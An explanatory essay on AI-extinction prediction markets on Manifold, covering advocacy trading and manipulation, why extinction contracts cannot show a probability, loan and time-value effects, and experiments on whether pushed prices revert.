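# AI-extinction prediction markets: trading to make a point, manipulation, and what the prices mean

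## AI-extinction markets on Manifold, and whether trading to make a point breaks the rules

In a prediction market, people buy and sell claims on the outcome of a future event, such as an election. AI-extinction markets, which users often call doom markets, are prediction markets on whether artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity by a stated date. Many of them are on Manifold, a website that opened in 2021, where anyone can start a market on almost any question and people bet with play money. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, describe Manifold as the largest prediction market website in the world by number of markets.

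One of these markets, created by a user named James Dillard, is titled "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2100". In June 2026 it stood at 14%, with 814 traders, according to a third-party listing of Manifold's *Markets by James Dillard*. People quote such prices as probabilities, so they read 14% as a 14% chance of extinction. How accurate that reading is depends partly on why the traders traded. Some buy shares because they expect a profit, but others may buy to make a point by moving the displayed price.

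### Shares, prices and mana

A YES share pays M1 (one unit of Manifold's play money) if the event happens, and a NO share pays M1 if it doesn't. Exactly one of the two pays, so their prices add up to M1. When the 2100 market is at 14%, a YES share costs about M0.14 and a NO share costs about M0.86.

The price is linked to probability because traders expect to profit when they think it is wrong. Suppose the market shows 14% and a trader thinks the true chance is 20%. Each YES share costs M0.14 and is worth M0.20 to that trader on average, so the trader buys and pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 5% values a NO share at M0.95, buys it for M0.86, and pushes the price down. Rasooly and Rozzi prove that even a cautious trader will buy some YES shares whenever their belief is above the price, and some NO shares whenever it is below. The price settles where the two pressures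 balance, and Manifold tells its users to interpret it as the probability of the event.

Traders don't need to find a partner because they trade with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. It holds a reserve of *y* YES shares and *n* NO shares and sets the price of YES at *n*/(*n* + *y*). When a trader spends *x* on YES, the program converts the payment into *x* YES shares and *x* NO shares and adds them to its reserves. It then gives the trader YES shares until the product of the two reserves returns to its value before the trade. The trader receives *x*(*n* + *x* + *y*)/(*n* + *x*) shares, and the average price per share rises with the size of the purchase.

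The smaller a market's reserves, or liquidity, the more a bet moves the price. If a market has 860 YES shares and 140 NO shares in reserve, the price is 14%. A trader who spends M100 on YES receives about 458 shares and raises the price to 32%. With reserves ten times larger, the same bet raises it only to about 15.7%. Doom markets often have small reserves. Kendiukhov, who created a set of them and advertised them on the discussion forum LessWrong, warned readers there that many were not liquid.

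Mana, Manifold's play money, is easy to get. Every new user receives M1,000 free and can earn more by betting well, keeping up a daily streak of predictions, or referring friends at M1,000 each. Users can also buy mana, but they cannot turn it into cash. In 2022 they could still direct it to charity at M100 to the dollar, according to Manifold's *Community FAQ*, but Manifold later limited this to a few prize questions. Manifold describes the remaining incentive as social prestige and a sense of progression. Turnover on the 2100 market has still been heavy, at 4.2 million (presumably in mana) according to the listing. That is about M5,200 per trader, compared with roughly M740 for Dillard's market on the 2026 basketball championship. However, turnover counts the same mana each time it changes hands, and an average doesn't show how unevenly people bet.

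Trust in the prices also depends on Manifold's record. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, and Rasooly and Rozzi found Manifold's markets "remarkably well-calibrated". *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the calibration as good by human standards but reports a persistent bias towards YES. It also reports a worse Brier score, which measures squared error, for Manifold (0.168) than for the rival site Metaculus (0.111), though the two sets of questions only partly overlap. All of this evidence comes from markets that ended with an answer. No extinction market can ever add a YES to that record, so good results on elections and basketball are only weak evidence that extinction prices are accurate.

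The user who creates a market also resolves it, deciding whether the answer is YES or NO, and Manifold then pays the winners. Moderators overturn creators only in exceptional circumstances. Under Manifold's instructions, moderators may correct a resolution that everyone agrees is wrong, and they may resolve a market whose creator is inactive, meaning the creator hasn't bet, commented or made a new market in the past two weeks. They may also resolve a market "N/A", which cancels it and returns the traders' mana. The rule on inactive creators will probably matter more than usual for a question that runs to 2100.

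### Four kinds of conduct that people call manipulation

A trader may simply hold an extreme belief. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 60% and buys YES at 14% can move a thin market a long way, and other users may well resent it. But that trader is reporting a forecast, which is what the market is meant to collect, so disagreeing with the forecast is not a reason to call the trade manipulation.

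An advocacy trader tries to move the displayed price to a level that supports a message, whether or not they expect a profit. The practice is far older than Manifold. Rasooly and Rozzi note that politicians have often bet on themselves, hoping to make their victory look more likely. Researchers have also traced attempts to move prices in American political markets in the early twentieth century.

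On most markets, an observer can guess at a trader's motive from their losses. Someone who keeps buying overpriced shares and losing mana probably wants something other than mana. On an extinction market, losses on YES reveal very little about motive, because nobody can collect on a YES share once humanity is gone. A sincere pessimist who holds YES to the end loses the stake just as an advocate does, though either could still profit by selling early to a more alarmed buyer.

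*Manifold Markets isn't very good* makes the plainest accusation of trading to make a point. It claims that a small number of very rich users have "pegged" a handful of long-term markets, often ones about AI extinction, at the levels they want, although this is "essentially guaranteed to lose mana". It suggests that they do this to highlight the risk. This is plausible, given how Manifold works. Users can place limit orders, which are standing offers to trade at a chosen probability, and Manifold fills these before using its automated market maker. If a user with enough mana placed a large order to buy YES at 14%, the price would not fall below 14% until sellers had filled the order. But the post doesn't identify any trader, market or bet. Documenting a case would require a trader's own statement of their motive, or at least a series of orders linked to a named trader, and the post provides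 neither.

Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices on Manifold to learn whether later traders would undo the changes, not to express their beliefs or make a point. Across 817 markets, they chose at random whether to bet YES, bet NO or leave the market alone. Each bet was just large enough to shift the price by five percentage points.

Trading through several accounts deceives people about who is trading, whatever the motive. Manifold's free starting balance makes this tempting, since opening ten accounts brings M10,000 and lets one person's opinion pass for ten people's. A count of 814 traders is therefore a count of accounts, and the number of people may be smaller. *Manifold Markets isn't very good* describes a related trick in which users gamble, run an account into debt, abandon it and open another. It also reports that puppet accounts persist although Manifold actively fights them, and that several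 of the site's highest earners of all time turned out to have used them.

The remaining kind of conduct interferes with the outcome. A trader might bring about the event they bet on, or a creator might resolve a market falsely to collect on their own shares. Nobody could profit by causing extinction, so false resolution is the only practical concern on a doom market. The 2022 *Community FAQ* allowed creators to bet in their own markets, and creators who resolved them wrongly faced no penalty then. Manifold's moderators now warn a creator who gains heavily from an ambiguous resolution. If the fraud is obvious or the creator repeats it, they correct or cancel the result and report the creator for a possible fine or ban.

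### What Manifold's rules cover

Manifold has been unusually relaxed about insider trading, or betting on private information. The 2022 *Community FAQ* describes it as "not only allowed, but encouraged", because prediction markets exist to reveal hidden information. It adds that employees are still bound by their company's policies on disclosing internal information, and that colluding with a market's creator would probably earn both parties a bad reputation. This openness can harm outsiders. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety was preparing a public statement, signed by the heads of leading AI companies, that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. *Manifold predicted the AI extinction statement* recounts how a Manifold market revealed the statement early, and the Center asked for the market to be deleted because it feared for the statement's impact. By contrast, Polymarket,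 where people bet real money, clarified in March 2026 that users may not bet on stolen confidential information or illegal tips, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026).

Manifold's current FAQ covers extra accounts only briefly. It lists auditing user activity among the ways Manifold keeps play fair, and it refers readers to separate Community Guidelines for account rules. Moderators can impose a trading ban, which stops a user from betting, sending mana to others or changing a market's liquidity, and they can treat repeat offenders more harshly.

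A user who buys YES on extinction from a single account to alarm people breaks no rule in Manifold's FAQ, its guidance for people who run markets, or its instructions to moderators. Manifold even recommends some bets that have little to do with forecasting, such as betting YES on a personal goal and inviting others to bet NO, as motivation to keep going. The 2022 *Community FAQ* also says that people "often goof around" with investments they do not expect to win.

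Manifold does single out extinction markets, but its concern is whether they can be resolved. Every market starts out ranked, which means that profits on it count towards the site's competitive leagues. Manifold's undated guidance for people who run markets, in place by January 2026, allows staff and moderators to unrank a market about something that "can never be resolved", and gives "Will all humans die by AI" as the example. The same clause covers any market that "could only ever resolve one way". That second description fits the 2100 market better, because it can resolve NO if people are alive at the deadline, but nobody would be left to resolve it YES.

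Under Manifold's guidance, a market that meets the description "may be changed to unranked", so an extinction market stays ranked until a moderator acts. The guidance does not establish that anyone has done so for the 2100 market. Ranking affects loans as well as league tables. Manifold offers users free daily loans of mana worth 1 to 3% of an open position's value, but only on ranked markets. Someone who bets NO on an unranked market has to leave the whole stake there until the market resolves or they sell.

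The guidance also lets Manifold stop subsidising such a market, though it may continue if the market seems valuable. The usual subsidy adds M20 of liquidity for each of the first 50 traders and M5 for each one after that, up to 10,000 traders, so a market with 814 traders would get M4,820. Without the subsidy, it takes less mana to move the price, and without loans or league credit, other traders have less reason to move it back. Manifold presumably wants to keep bets that can't pay out from distorting its leagues, but when moderators apply the clause, they also weaken the main check on advocacy trades, which is other traders' incentive to correct the price.

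Real-money platforms are stricter. Polymarket's *Market Integrity* prohibits manipulation and attempted manipulation on its US exchange, including spoofing (placing orders one intends to cancel) and wash trading (trading with oneself). Kalshi's *Prohibited trading* bars any trading that is "fraudulent, abusive, manipulative, or deceptive". That wording is so broad that a trader who openly bought shares to send a message could not be sure the rule allowed it.

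### The arguments for and against advocacy trades

The best defense of an advocacy trade is that the trader pays for the statement and anyone can bet against it. In the thin market described earlier, an advocate spends M100 to raise the price from 14% to 32%. NO shares then fall from M0.86 to M0.68, so someone who thinks extinction is unlikely can buy them at a discount funded by the advocate. People who disagree with a billboard can't profit from it this way. The trade is also public. Since June 2022, Manifold has shown every bet on the market's page and the user's profile, so readers can check which accounts are holding the price in place.

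The payment is small, however. At the 2022 rate, M1,000 was worth ten dollars, and a new user gets that much free. Betting against an advocate is also less valuable on these markets, because a trader who buys the discounted NO shares may wait until 2100 to be paid.

The strongest argument against trading to make a point is that it can mislead people who never trade. Manifold presents its prices as probabilities and recommends them to anyone with a decision to make. A reader who sees "14%" in an article takes it for a forecast and cannot tell how much of it comes from people trading to make a point. The mana an advocate loses goes to other traders, and the misled reader gets none of it. Advocates could express their views more candidly in Manifold's ordinary polls, where users vote without betting.

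This objection is strongest when a trader pushes the price past what they believe. Two purchases that look identical on Manifold can differ in this respect. Someone who thinks extinction is 40% likely and buys until the market shows 40% has reported their opinion honestly, even if they did it to make a point. But someone who thinks it is 5% likely and buys up to 40%, because a frightening number might move legislators, has published a forecast they know to be false.

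## The case that an extinction market cannot show a probability

An advocate who publishes a false forecast can do harm on an extinction market because other traders have very little reason to push the price back. Even if every trader on the 2100 market were well informed and wanted only to win mana, the price would not settle at the probability of extinction.

### What each share can pay

Nobody can collect on a YES share once humanity is gone, so its payout is worth nothing to a trader, whether they put the risk at 1% or 90%. Either trader does better by buying NO at any price below its M1 payout, because NO pays in every future in which they can use mana. If traders cared only about payouts and didn't mind waiting, they would keep buying NO until the displayed probability reached zero, whatever they believed about AI.

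The economist Robin Hanson, in *Refuge Markets*, calls this an "obvious problem" for speculation about the end of the world, since "no one is left afterward to collect on bets". The 14% on the 2100 market must therefore come from something other than the expected payout. There are odd exceptions. Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030* counts only biological humans, and a user named jack pointed out that YES holders could collect if everyone had uploaded their minds to computers and Manifold still existed. Few traders are likely to be paying M0.14 for that possibility.

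The same asymmetry affects who ends up with mana. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, a post about using betting markets to guide policy, observes that people who overestimate an existential risk gradually lose their money, while people who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens. Each extinction market that reaches its deadline resolves NO and moves mana from pessimists to optimists, even if the pessimists estimated the risk correctly.

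### Catastrophes that some people survive

The argument extends to disasters that kill many people and leave others alive. Let *E* be the disaster and *S* the outcome in which a given trader survives and can still collect. To that trader, a YES share is worth P(*E* and *S*) and a NO share is worth P(not *E* and *S*). The trader has no preference between them when their prices stand in the same ratio as those values. Since the two prices add up to M1, the price of YES is then:

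P(*E* and *S*) / P(*S*)

The market price is the probability of the disaster given that the trader survives. The gap between the price and the true probability is the anthropic bias. No trader survives extinction, so the price of an extinction contract is zero.

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing more than 5% of people, including an 8% chance of killing everyone. Out of 100 cases, the trader survives in 92 and can collect on YES in only 2. The price should then be 2/92, or about 2.2%, for an event with a 10% chance. This assumes the trader survives every partial disaster. If a partial disaster kills a quarter of humanity, the trader shares that risk, and the price falls to about 1.6%.

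Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who considers extinction by AI highly likely, made this point in a comment on Manifold's market *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, which stood at 5%. He wrote that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone, so traders were pricing only the chance that AI kills half a billion people "without disrupting Manifold settlement". Another user asked why the death toll should jump from nobody to everybody. The size of the bias depends heavily on the answer. If the true probability is 10% and extinction accounts for only 2 of those 10 points, the price should be 8/98, or 8.2%, which is fairly close to the true figure.

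The bias can also raise a price. In a toy model posted on LessWrong, a contract pays $1 if a die shows 4, 5 or 6, so it ought to cost 50 cents. But a roll of 1 cancels the bet, as the trader's death would. Three of the five remaining rolls win, so the contract is worth 60 cents. The model treats death as a refund, whereas a real trader who dies has still given up the stake. This difference would not change the ratio between the YES and NO prices, because a trader who could have spent the stake before dying would value both contracts less, in the same proportion.

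For most questions the bias is small. Suppose there is a 3% chance of extinction this year, and some event would cut it to 0.2%. If the event has a 9% chance of happening, its price should be about 9.3%. In an extinction market, the bias reduces the price to zero.

### Bets that pay before the end

People can still bet on extinction if the pessimist is paid in advance. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2026) describes paying Greg Colburn $250 up front. If humans are still on the Earth's surface on January 1, 2030, Colburn owes Caplan $500, adjusted for inflation. Caplan made a bet on the same terms with Yudkowsky in 2017. Colburn can use the money before any extinction, and leaving interest aside, the deal favours him only if the chance of extinction is above 50%. Caplan, however, has to trust Colburn to pay up. Manifold takes the pessimist's stake at the start,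 which removes the need for trust but leaves the pessimist with no reason to bet.

Hanson proposed trading tickets to a refuge that could survive a disaster, because they would keep their value until very near the end. Comparing their price with that of tickets to an ordinary resort could show how likely traders thought a catastrophe was. Fox, in *Bets on an Extreme Future*, objects that this works only for disasters in which a shelter helps, the ticket holder has time to reach it, and people still honour tickets. A sudden attack by a superintelligent AI would probably meet none of these conditions. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* instead recommends markets on events that people survive and that happen repeatedly, such as laboratory accidents, so that overly optimistic traders also lose money.

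### Why a price that is too high can stay there

The payout argument predicts a price of zero, and the 2100 market is nowhere near zero. Much of the explanation is the time cost. A trader who is certain that humanity will survive can buy NO at 1 − *p*, where *p* is the displayed probability, and collect M1 after *T* years. The yearly return is:

(1/(1 − *p*))^(1/*T*) − 1

At 14%, a NO share costs M0.86 and gains 16% if the market resolves NO, or about 0.2% a year over the 73 years to 2100. Almost any other bet on Manifold pays better, so even a trader who is sure that 14% is far too high has little reason to correct it.

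Solving the formula for price gives the price at which correcting the market becomes worthwhile. The table shows the highest price that a trader certain of survival would leave uncorrected, for each yearly return the trader might want.

| Years to deadline | Wants 1% a year | Wants 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9% | 13.6% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 38.6% |
| 73 | 51.6% | 97.2% |

A trader who wants 5% a year would let the 2100 market rise to 97% before buying NO and holding it to the end.

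*Problems with Manifold's Loan System*, an essay on the blog Zero Expectation, explains why waiting for a market to resolve distorts its price toward 50%. Buyers of YES and buyers of NO both pay in full at the start, so delay makes both shares less attractive, especially the more expensive one, which ties up more mana.

Real-money markets show the same pattern over much shorter periods. Traders exchanged about $3.3 million on a Polymarket market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. Bloomberg reported the return on betting NO in *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026). Neyman's *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year* gives a more ordinary example. In June 2024, Polymarket's price implied a 6.5% chance that the Democrats would win Kentucky, when the true chance was more like 1%. Traders were passing up a fairly safe 16% a year to keep their cash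 free for other bets.

On an extinction market, the worthless payout pushes the price down, but the cost of tying up money stops traders from pushing it to zero. For traders who want a return of just 1% a year, the 2100 market could sit anywhere between zero and 52% without offering a worthwhile trade, whatever they believe about AI.

### Reselling YES before the end

The most obvious reply is that traders can sell their YES shares before any extinction happens. A trader who buys at 14% and sells at 20% gains 43%, perhaps within months, and can then spend the mana.

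Reasoning back from the last date undermines this. On the final day, a buyer of YES gets nothing if people survive and cannot collect if they don't, so a buyer who wants mana will offer nothing. On the day before, traders know they won't be able to resell, so they offer nothing either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the present. If all traders reason this way and expect each other to, a YES share has no resale value today.

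Actual traders don't all reason like this, and the argument fails as soon as somebody is likely to want YES for another reason, such as advocacy or the fun of betting play money. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* (2024) compares trading on markets that may never resolve with a Keynesian beauty contest, in which judges win by guessing what the other judges will choose. Its example is Manifold's market on whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory, which often moves with the opinions of a few prominent traders.

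NO holders who sell their shares early to free their stake can also raise the price of YES. Neyman thinks this is why people bought YES on the return of Christ. According to the passage quoted in Protos' *Why Polymarket users are betting that Jesus Christ will return*, the buyers expected other traders to run short of cash and pay a premium to get out. If the price went from 3% to 6%, the buyers would double their money even if nobody believed in the event. This source of value fades near the deadline, because a NO holder with a week left won't pay much to leave early.

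A resale price could still contain some information about AI. Traders may become more alarmed as evidence of danger builds up, and buying YES now is a bet that they will. Fox discusses bets on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and presumably know more, and calls the method "indirect and imperfect". It is weaker still on an extinction market, because the later traders face the same worthless payout, so the price is at best a forecast of future opinion.

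Yudkowsky created a market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030 that is due to resolve N/A in 2027, so traders can gain only by reselling their shares when the price changes. At one point it stood at 13%, while an ordinary Manifold market on the same question stood at 5%. The difference may show how far the payout problem lowers an ordinary price. It may also mean that his market attracts people who agree with him. The design also has a flaw, because under Manifold's current FAQ an N/A resolution takes back any profit that traders made by selling early.

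### Status and sincere answers

Another reply is that Manifold's traders don't play for money, so a user who thinks extinction is likely can buy YES as a sincere answer and lose very little. Some users do argue sincerely about the probability. Under the 2030 extinction market, jack defended 14% as "not absurd" by multiplying five Metaculus forecasts, from the arrival of advanced AI to the death of the last survivors. The product was 3.6%, but jack argued that the true figure was much higher because the steps are correlated.

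This is a good reason to think the price contains some real opinion. But prediction markets are useful because careless traders lose mana to careful ones, and neither sincerity nor the prestige that Manifold offers replaces that incentive. If a prediction of extinction comes true, nobody will be left to credit the trader, so any status a YES buyer gains has to come earlier, from users who like the position. jack agreed that on existential risks the usual incentives "turn into a negative".

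As jack noticed, the market on extinction from any cause was priced below another Manifold market, on extinction by AI, even though extinction from any cause includes extinction by AI. On an election, traders would buy YES on the broader question and NO on the narrower one until the prices were consistent. Here, buying YES wastes mana, so nobody has a reason to raise the broader market's price, which is too low.

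### Manifold's loans

The most practical way to keep traders' mana from being tied up while they wait is to lend against their open positions, as Manifold does. Users commenting on *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026) recall that Manifold introduced these loans largely to encourage long-term bets.

Manifold's loan terms have changed repeatedly. It once lent 4% of a position a day, according to a comment on *Manifold should lean into the loans system and improve it* (2026). In 2024, while planning to introduce cash prizes, Manifold announced that loans would end after April 30, according to a notice quoted in *Manifold exploring real cash prizes*. A frequent trader who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as "Manifold user" didn't think much had been lost, because the loans had "masked the problem by allowing people to overleverage". Loans were back by 2025, and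 by early January 2026 the daily rate had fallen from 1.5% to 1%.

Later that month, Manifold's *New financial system* (2026) introduced margin loans, which users can request at any time, at 0.03% interest a day. That compounds to about 11.6% a year, so borrowing at this rate to hold a NO share that earns 0.2% loses money. Manifold also tried paying 5% a year on open positions, but stopped because users were creating fake markets to collect the interest. Under the current FAQ, only subscribers can take margin loans, but every user can claim the free daily loans.

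Free loans make long-term bets more attractive. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* describes a version in which Manifold returns 1% of the remaining locked stake each day. The loans barely matter in the essay's example of a week-long bet on a coin flip, but over a year they release about 97% of the stake. Suppose a trader who is certain of survival buys 100 NO shares on the 2100 market for M86 and values future mana at 1% less for each year of delay. Without loans, the purchase is worth about M38 less than it costs. With them, the trader comes out about M6.50 ahead. A trader who discounts by 5% a year still loses slightly even with loans, because a profit of M14 in 2100 is worth only M0.40 today.

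Manifold also caps loans on any one market at 5% of a user's equity (the value of their positions minus what they owe), so our trader needs M1,720 of equity to borrow the full M86. A free user's total loans cannot exceed their equity, and a loan against a 2100 market could use up part of that allowance for 73 years. One user commenting on the January changes concluded that short-term markets were now the better strategy because they return a profit sooner.

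If a moderator unranks the market, new loans stop, and a patient trader who buys NO there is back to losing M38.

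## Whether a pushed price stays pushed

Traders have little reason to undo an advocacy trade on an extinction market, although most economists expect them to undo such trades quickly on ordinary markets. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) describes the literature as having "largely concluded that manipulation need not impair price accuracy". Macey and Enriques call manipulation through trading "usually self-defeating" in a heading of *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (2026).

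### The argument that manipulators improve prices

Hanson goes further and argues that manipulators make prices more accurate. If people know that rich manipulators are active, more traders come to profit from betting against them, and they work harder to find the true odds. *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on Overcoming Bias, argues that money from coal and oil companies would improve a betting market on climate change, in answer to the worry that these companies would distort it.

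Hanson and Oprea (2009) model this mathematically in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*. Their manipulator has a target price and suffers a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between the target and the actual price. The other traders don't know the target but know roughly what to expect. If they expect a push of five points upward, they discount a five-point rise and bet against it, so the average target has no effect on the price. Only the unpredictable part of the manipulator's trading affects the price. It lowers the price as often as it raises it, and it gives informed traders more bad bets to profit from. Research becomes more profitable, so more traders do it, and average accuracy can rise.

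This claim is about averages. The Overcoming Bias post acknowledges that a manipulator who wants a high price more badly than other traders suspect will still get one, and that the theory isn't "an absolute guarantee".

The model depends on traders willing to bet heavily for a small expected gain. Hanson and Oprea announced an earlier version in *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004) and said they assumed risk-neutrality, meaning that traders care only about their average profit and not about the chance of a large loss. Bayesian Investor's *manipulating futures markets* (2004) called the argument unconvincing for this reason. A commenter on the post defended the assumption for thin markets, where people bet only a small part of their wealth. That defense is weaker on Manifold, where the relevant wealth is a user's mana and many users have little.

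Laboratory experiments have had mixed results. Hanson, Oprea and David Porter reported in 2006 that manipulators in an experimental market could not make its prices less accurate, because the other traders adjusted the prices at which they were willing to trade. But in a later experiment, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found that single-minded manipulators with enough money could destroy a market's ability to gather information and could mislead people who used its prices to make forecasts. A determined advocate with a large mana balance looks more like the manipulators in the second experiment.

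### Attempts on election markets

The best historical evidence that manipulated prices recover quickly comes from *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006), which studied three American betting markets. On October 15, 2004, a single trader on TradeSports, an online exchange, drove the price of George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 within a few minutes. The effect was no longer statistically detectable five minutes after the attack began. An earlier attack cut the price by 13 points, and its effect took about 45 minutes to wear off.

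In New York's election betting between 1880 and 1944, party operatives bet openly, and newspapers often accused them of rigging the odds. Rhode and Strumpf collected 3,701 daily prices and 46 such accusations. Prices in presidential races typically moved back within days. But when Rhode and Strumpf added state and city races, the prices that Democrats had allegedly pushed up were still above their earlier range five days later.

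Neither of those records shows why the traders acted, so one of the two researchers ran an experiment on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange, during the 2000 presidential campaign. He made 11 planned attacks, using a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which party to back. He bet $3,116 in total, about 2% of all trading. Other traders undid half of the average price change within two hours and all of it within twelve. The effects of attacks in the second half of the campaign took about a day to disappear.

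These markets were busy and paid out within weeks or months, so correcting a price was worthwhile. Some of the attacks were also crude. Bayesian Investor pointed out that an experienced manipulator would move a price patiently and cheaply rather than drive it from 55 to 10 in minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi add that one can't tell from a historical record where a price would have gone without the attack, and that the Iowa experiment covered only two closely related markets.

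### What it costs to push a price back

Manifold's pricing rule is another obstacle to correcting a pushed price. For example, if a market's reserves of YES and NO shares must multiply to 1,000,000, the automated market maker holds 3,000 YES shares and about 333 NO shares at a price of 10%, ignoring fees and limit orders. If an advocate spends M167 on YES, the NO reserve rises to 500 and the YES reserve must fall to 2,000. The price becomes 500/2,500, or 20%, and the advocate receives about 1,167 YES shares.

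To restore the price to 10%, another trader has to spend M1,000 on NO, which brings the YES reserve back to 3,000. That trader receives 1,167 NO shares and earns M167 if NO wins, the same amount the advocate loses. The trader therefore stakes six times what the advocate spent, and M1,000 is a new user's entire free balance.

For a push from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the corrector's stake divided by the advocate's is:

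√[(1 − *p*₀)(1 − *p*₁) / (*p*₀*p*₁)]

Reversing a push from 45% to 55% takes as much mana as the push itself, but reversing a push from 5% to 10% takes about 13 times as much. Alarming people about an unlikely event therefore takes little mana, and the lower the starting price, the more mana it takes to push the price back.

Caution makes a full correction even less likely. A trader who believes that 10% was right expects to gain only M50 by moving the price back there, and has a 10% chance of losing M1,000. Suppose this trader owns M1,000 and has logarithmic utility, so that each doubling of wealth is equally valuable to them. They would stake about M344 and stop when the price reached 15.4%, so more than half of the push would remain.

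People who already hold YES can reverse an upward push more cheaply, by selling their shares. Selling 1,167 YES shares returns the price to 10% and brings in M167. On an extinction market, this may be the most dependable check on an upward push, because a speculator who bought YES to resell it gets paid immediately.

Rasooly and Rozzi simulated many such traders. Their basic simulation has 11 traders with M100 each, whose beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and an outsider who pushes the price from 50% to 55%. Once the price settled, the traders had undone only about 40% of the push. With 61 traders, they undid 82%, because together they had more mana to bet. Traders undid less of the push when they treated the price as evidence. They undid a third of it if they moved their beliefs 40% of the way towards the displayed price, and none if they adopted the price as their belief.

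### The experiment on Manifold

Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi tested these predictions with their random five-point pushes on 817 Manifold markets. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

The pushes opened a gap of 10 points between the average price of the markets pushed up and that of the markets pushed down. The gap was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60, so later traders had undone 25%, 31% and then 44% of the original move. At each date, random price changes would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The 60-day figure is the least precise, with a margin of error of roughly 2.6 points either way. It also includes 46 markets that had already resolved, whose final prices a small bet could not influence. Without them, the 60-day gap was 5.9 points.

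The gap combines two opposite pushes, so a single five-point push left a change of a little under three points after two months. That was much more than Rasooly and Rozzi expected when they planned the experiment. They guessed that only about 3 points of the 10-point gap, or about 1.5 points per push, would remain after one week.

Prices corrected faster in some kinds of market. For each trait, the table compares the gap after a week in markets above and below the median, except that for Metaculus it compares markets whose question also appeared there with those whose question did not. The *p*-value is the chance of finding a difference at least that large if the trait made no difference.

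| Trait | Gap if high (or on Metaculus) | Gap if low (or not) | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of traders | 6.7 points | 8.3 points | 0.056 |
| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 points | 7.7 points | 0.096 |
| Trading in the past 24 hours | 4.9 points | 8.1 points | 0.041 |
| Number of comments | 6.9 points | 8.4 points | 0.071 |
| Total trading | 6.9 points | 8.1 points | 0.191 |

Reversion was 33% in markets with many traders and 17% in markets with few. It was 47% for questions that also appeared on Metaculus and 23% for the others. All five differences are in the direction the model predicts, but only the one for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level. The evidence on Metaculus is especially thin because only about 9% of the markets had a counterpart there. Rasooly and Rozzi also didn't assign these traits at random, so busy markets may differ from quiet ones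 in other ways that affect reversion.

Even the quarter of markets with the most traders, 56 on average, undid only 37% of the push in a week.

Rasooly and Rozzi tested whether people correct prices faster when real money is at stake. They used markets that Manifold briefly ran in Sweepcash, a currency that users could exchange for dollars at about one to one. From December 2024 to February 2025 they pushed 110 of these markets up or down by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. They chose four points because their earlier paper was already circulating and repeated five-point moves might have given them away. The 8-point gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down fell to 5.9 points after a day and 4.6 after six days, a reversion of 42%.

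Reversion looks faster in the Sweepcash markets than in the mana markets, but the sample was small and Sweepcash markets were busier on average. Among markets with some trading in the previous day, reversion was 51% for mana and 43% for Sweepcash, so real money by itself doesn't seem to have made much difference. The experiment ended a day early because Manifold closed the Sweepcash markets in February 2025.

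### How far the results apply to extinction markets

The experiment did not include any market as long-running as the one on extinction by 2100. Rasooly and Rozzi left out questions that would not resolve by the end of 2025, partly because they thought very long-run markets might be easier to manipulate. Their sample included 103 markets about AI, but none had the decades-long wait that cuts the yearly return on correcting a price to almost nothing.

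Manifold users also had better incentives during most of the experiment than they do now, because they could still give mana to charity at the 2022 rate. Users cared about the rate. When Manifold announced in April 2024 that it would cut it to a tenth, the number of donations to the most popular charity fund rose more than a hundredfold in the following week. Now that this option is mostly gone, prices may revert less than they did in the experiment, even in short-term markets.

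In the experiment, however, markets with more traders tended to recover faster. The 2100 market has 814 traders, while the largest in the experiment had 300 when Rasooly and Rozzi placed their bet. But the extra traders help only if they have views of their own and some of them want to bet against the push. People disagree enormously about extinction and have no past cases to consult, so some will presumably treat the price itself as evidence. In the simulations, both disagreement and learning from the price made a push last longer.

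The direction of the push should matter far more in an extinction market than it did in the experiment, where Rasooly and Rozzi found no clear difference between YES and NO bets. Suppose someone wants to reassure people and spends M1,000 on NO, which lowers the price from 20% to 10%. They get back M1,167 if humanity survives. Another trader could reverse the push by spending only M167 on YES, but YES pays out only if humanity goes extinct, when no one could collect. Hanson and Oprea's informed traders would therefore get no payout for correcting this push, and only a poor return for buying NO to correct a push in the other direction.

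Rasooly and Rozzi made one small, unannounced bet per market, which other traders could easily have mistaken for news. If an advocate openly declares the purpose of a trade, others have no reason to learn from it, and in Hanson and Oprea's model they would discount it completely. But an open campaign can recruit supporters to trade too. Giberson's *More on Prediction Market Manipulation* describes how the website of James Miceli, a candidate for the US Congress, urged supporters to buy his shares on Inkling, a play-money market. Rasooly and Rozzi think repeated bets of varying size would work better than their single push, so their results underestimate what they believe a manipulator could do. They also suspect that very large pushes would fail because nobody would find the new price believable.

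Nobody seems to have repeated the Manifold experiment, but *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible result from a simulated election market. Rich traders with biased beliefs moved the price temporarily, in proportion to their share of the market's money. The distortion lasted longer when other bettors followed the price or were slow to change their minds. Each simulated bettor received a new, imperfect reading of public opinion at every step, which helped pull the price back. Traders on an extinction market get news about AI, but nothing comparable to a regular reading of the true answer.

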